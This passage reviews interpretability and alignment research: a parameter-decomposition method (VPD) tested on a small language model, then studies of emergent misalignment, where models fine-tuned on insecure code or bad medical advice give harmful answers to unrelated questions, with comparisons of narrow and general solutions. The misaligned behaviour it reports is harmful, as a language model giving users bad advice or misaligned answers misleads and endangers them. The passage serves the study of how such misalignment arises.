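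A misleading decomposition could pass a test that removes all the unneeded components at once. Two components might cancel each other, so that removing both does no harm but removing either one does. A decomposition could even have a separate component for every training example, which would reproduce the outputs without explaining anything. SPD's random removal is a stricter test that can expose such faults, but it samples only some of the possible combinations and may miss the most damaging ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore introduce a version called VPD, which also searches for the combination of supposedly unneeded components whose removal does the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand it.

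They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used 9,972 pieces, of which an average of 205 (2.1%) mattered at any one position in a text. This is another way for a network to depend on few directions. The set in use at each position is small, but it changes from token to token, and the whole collection is large.

The pieces reproduce the model only roughly. With all of them present, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. With only those that had any importance for the current token, it was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12% of its training. Some combinations of "unimportant" pieces also turned out to be essential. When the researchers searched for harmful removals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, but 40 after 320 steps.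 They argue that demanding complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can always exploit random interference between unused pieces, but they expected to do much better than this.

How researchers test a decomposition can change the explanation it gives. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that made this prediction with everything else switched off. When other pieces could interfere, the 14 failed completely, and an explanation that withstood interference needed 158. The small set did identify some important parts, since removing just two pieces from the full model cut the probability to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing punctuation.

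They also edited the model by hand. One piece was active mainly at the start of text emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". This worked, but LoRA trained on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. They had chosen the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it. The experiment is evidence that these pieces do what their labels suggest, at least in favourable cases. The largest models in use have thousands of times as many parameters as this one, and it is not yet known whether the method can scale that far.

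### General and narrow fine-tuned solutions

Researchers have also used ideas about flatness to explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues gave this name to their finding that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code could start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The effect is puzzling because a model could fit the same training data by misbehaving only when writing code.

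The research update *Narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* compares these two kinds of solution. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

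They then compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the model's activations, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 one. In all three, the general solution reached a lower training loss with a smaller change to the model. They also mixed random noise into each trained change x, replacing it with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is perpendicular to x. For any amount of noise ε, the loss of the narrow solution rose more. And when they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solutions turned into general ones.

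Flatness may not be the cause of this apparent preference for flat minima. The general solution also had the lower loss, so ordinary descent would favour it even if both solutions were equally flat. A narrow solution that drifts away once the penalty is removed was probably never a minimum of the training loss. The noise test is also slightly uneven. If y is as long as x, the narrow solutions received more noise in absolute terms because they were typically larger.

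One of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution might have a higher loss because it has to recognise medical questions before misbehaving, and even rare failures add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general model always gives the training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the rest, its average loss is 0.83, although it does better most of the time. The post does not test this hypothesis directly.

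In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that behaved better on general questions and had a similar or lower training loss. This is consistent with narrow solutions being hard to reach, though a different search might have found one.

Other results cast doubt on how general the general solution is. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by about half. In one model, the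 directions in activation space associated with misalignment after medical and insecure-code training were almost perpendicular, and removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model made it more misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports sensitivity to superficial features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length.

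So a solution that looks general on chat-style questions may be fairly local in the space of possible prompts. The comparison of loss, size and robustness still holds for the medical data, but all three measurements used the training data, so they can't show how either solution behaves on prompts far from it.
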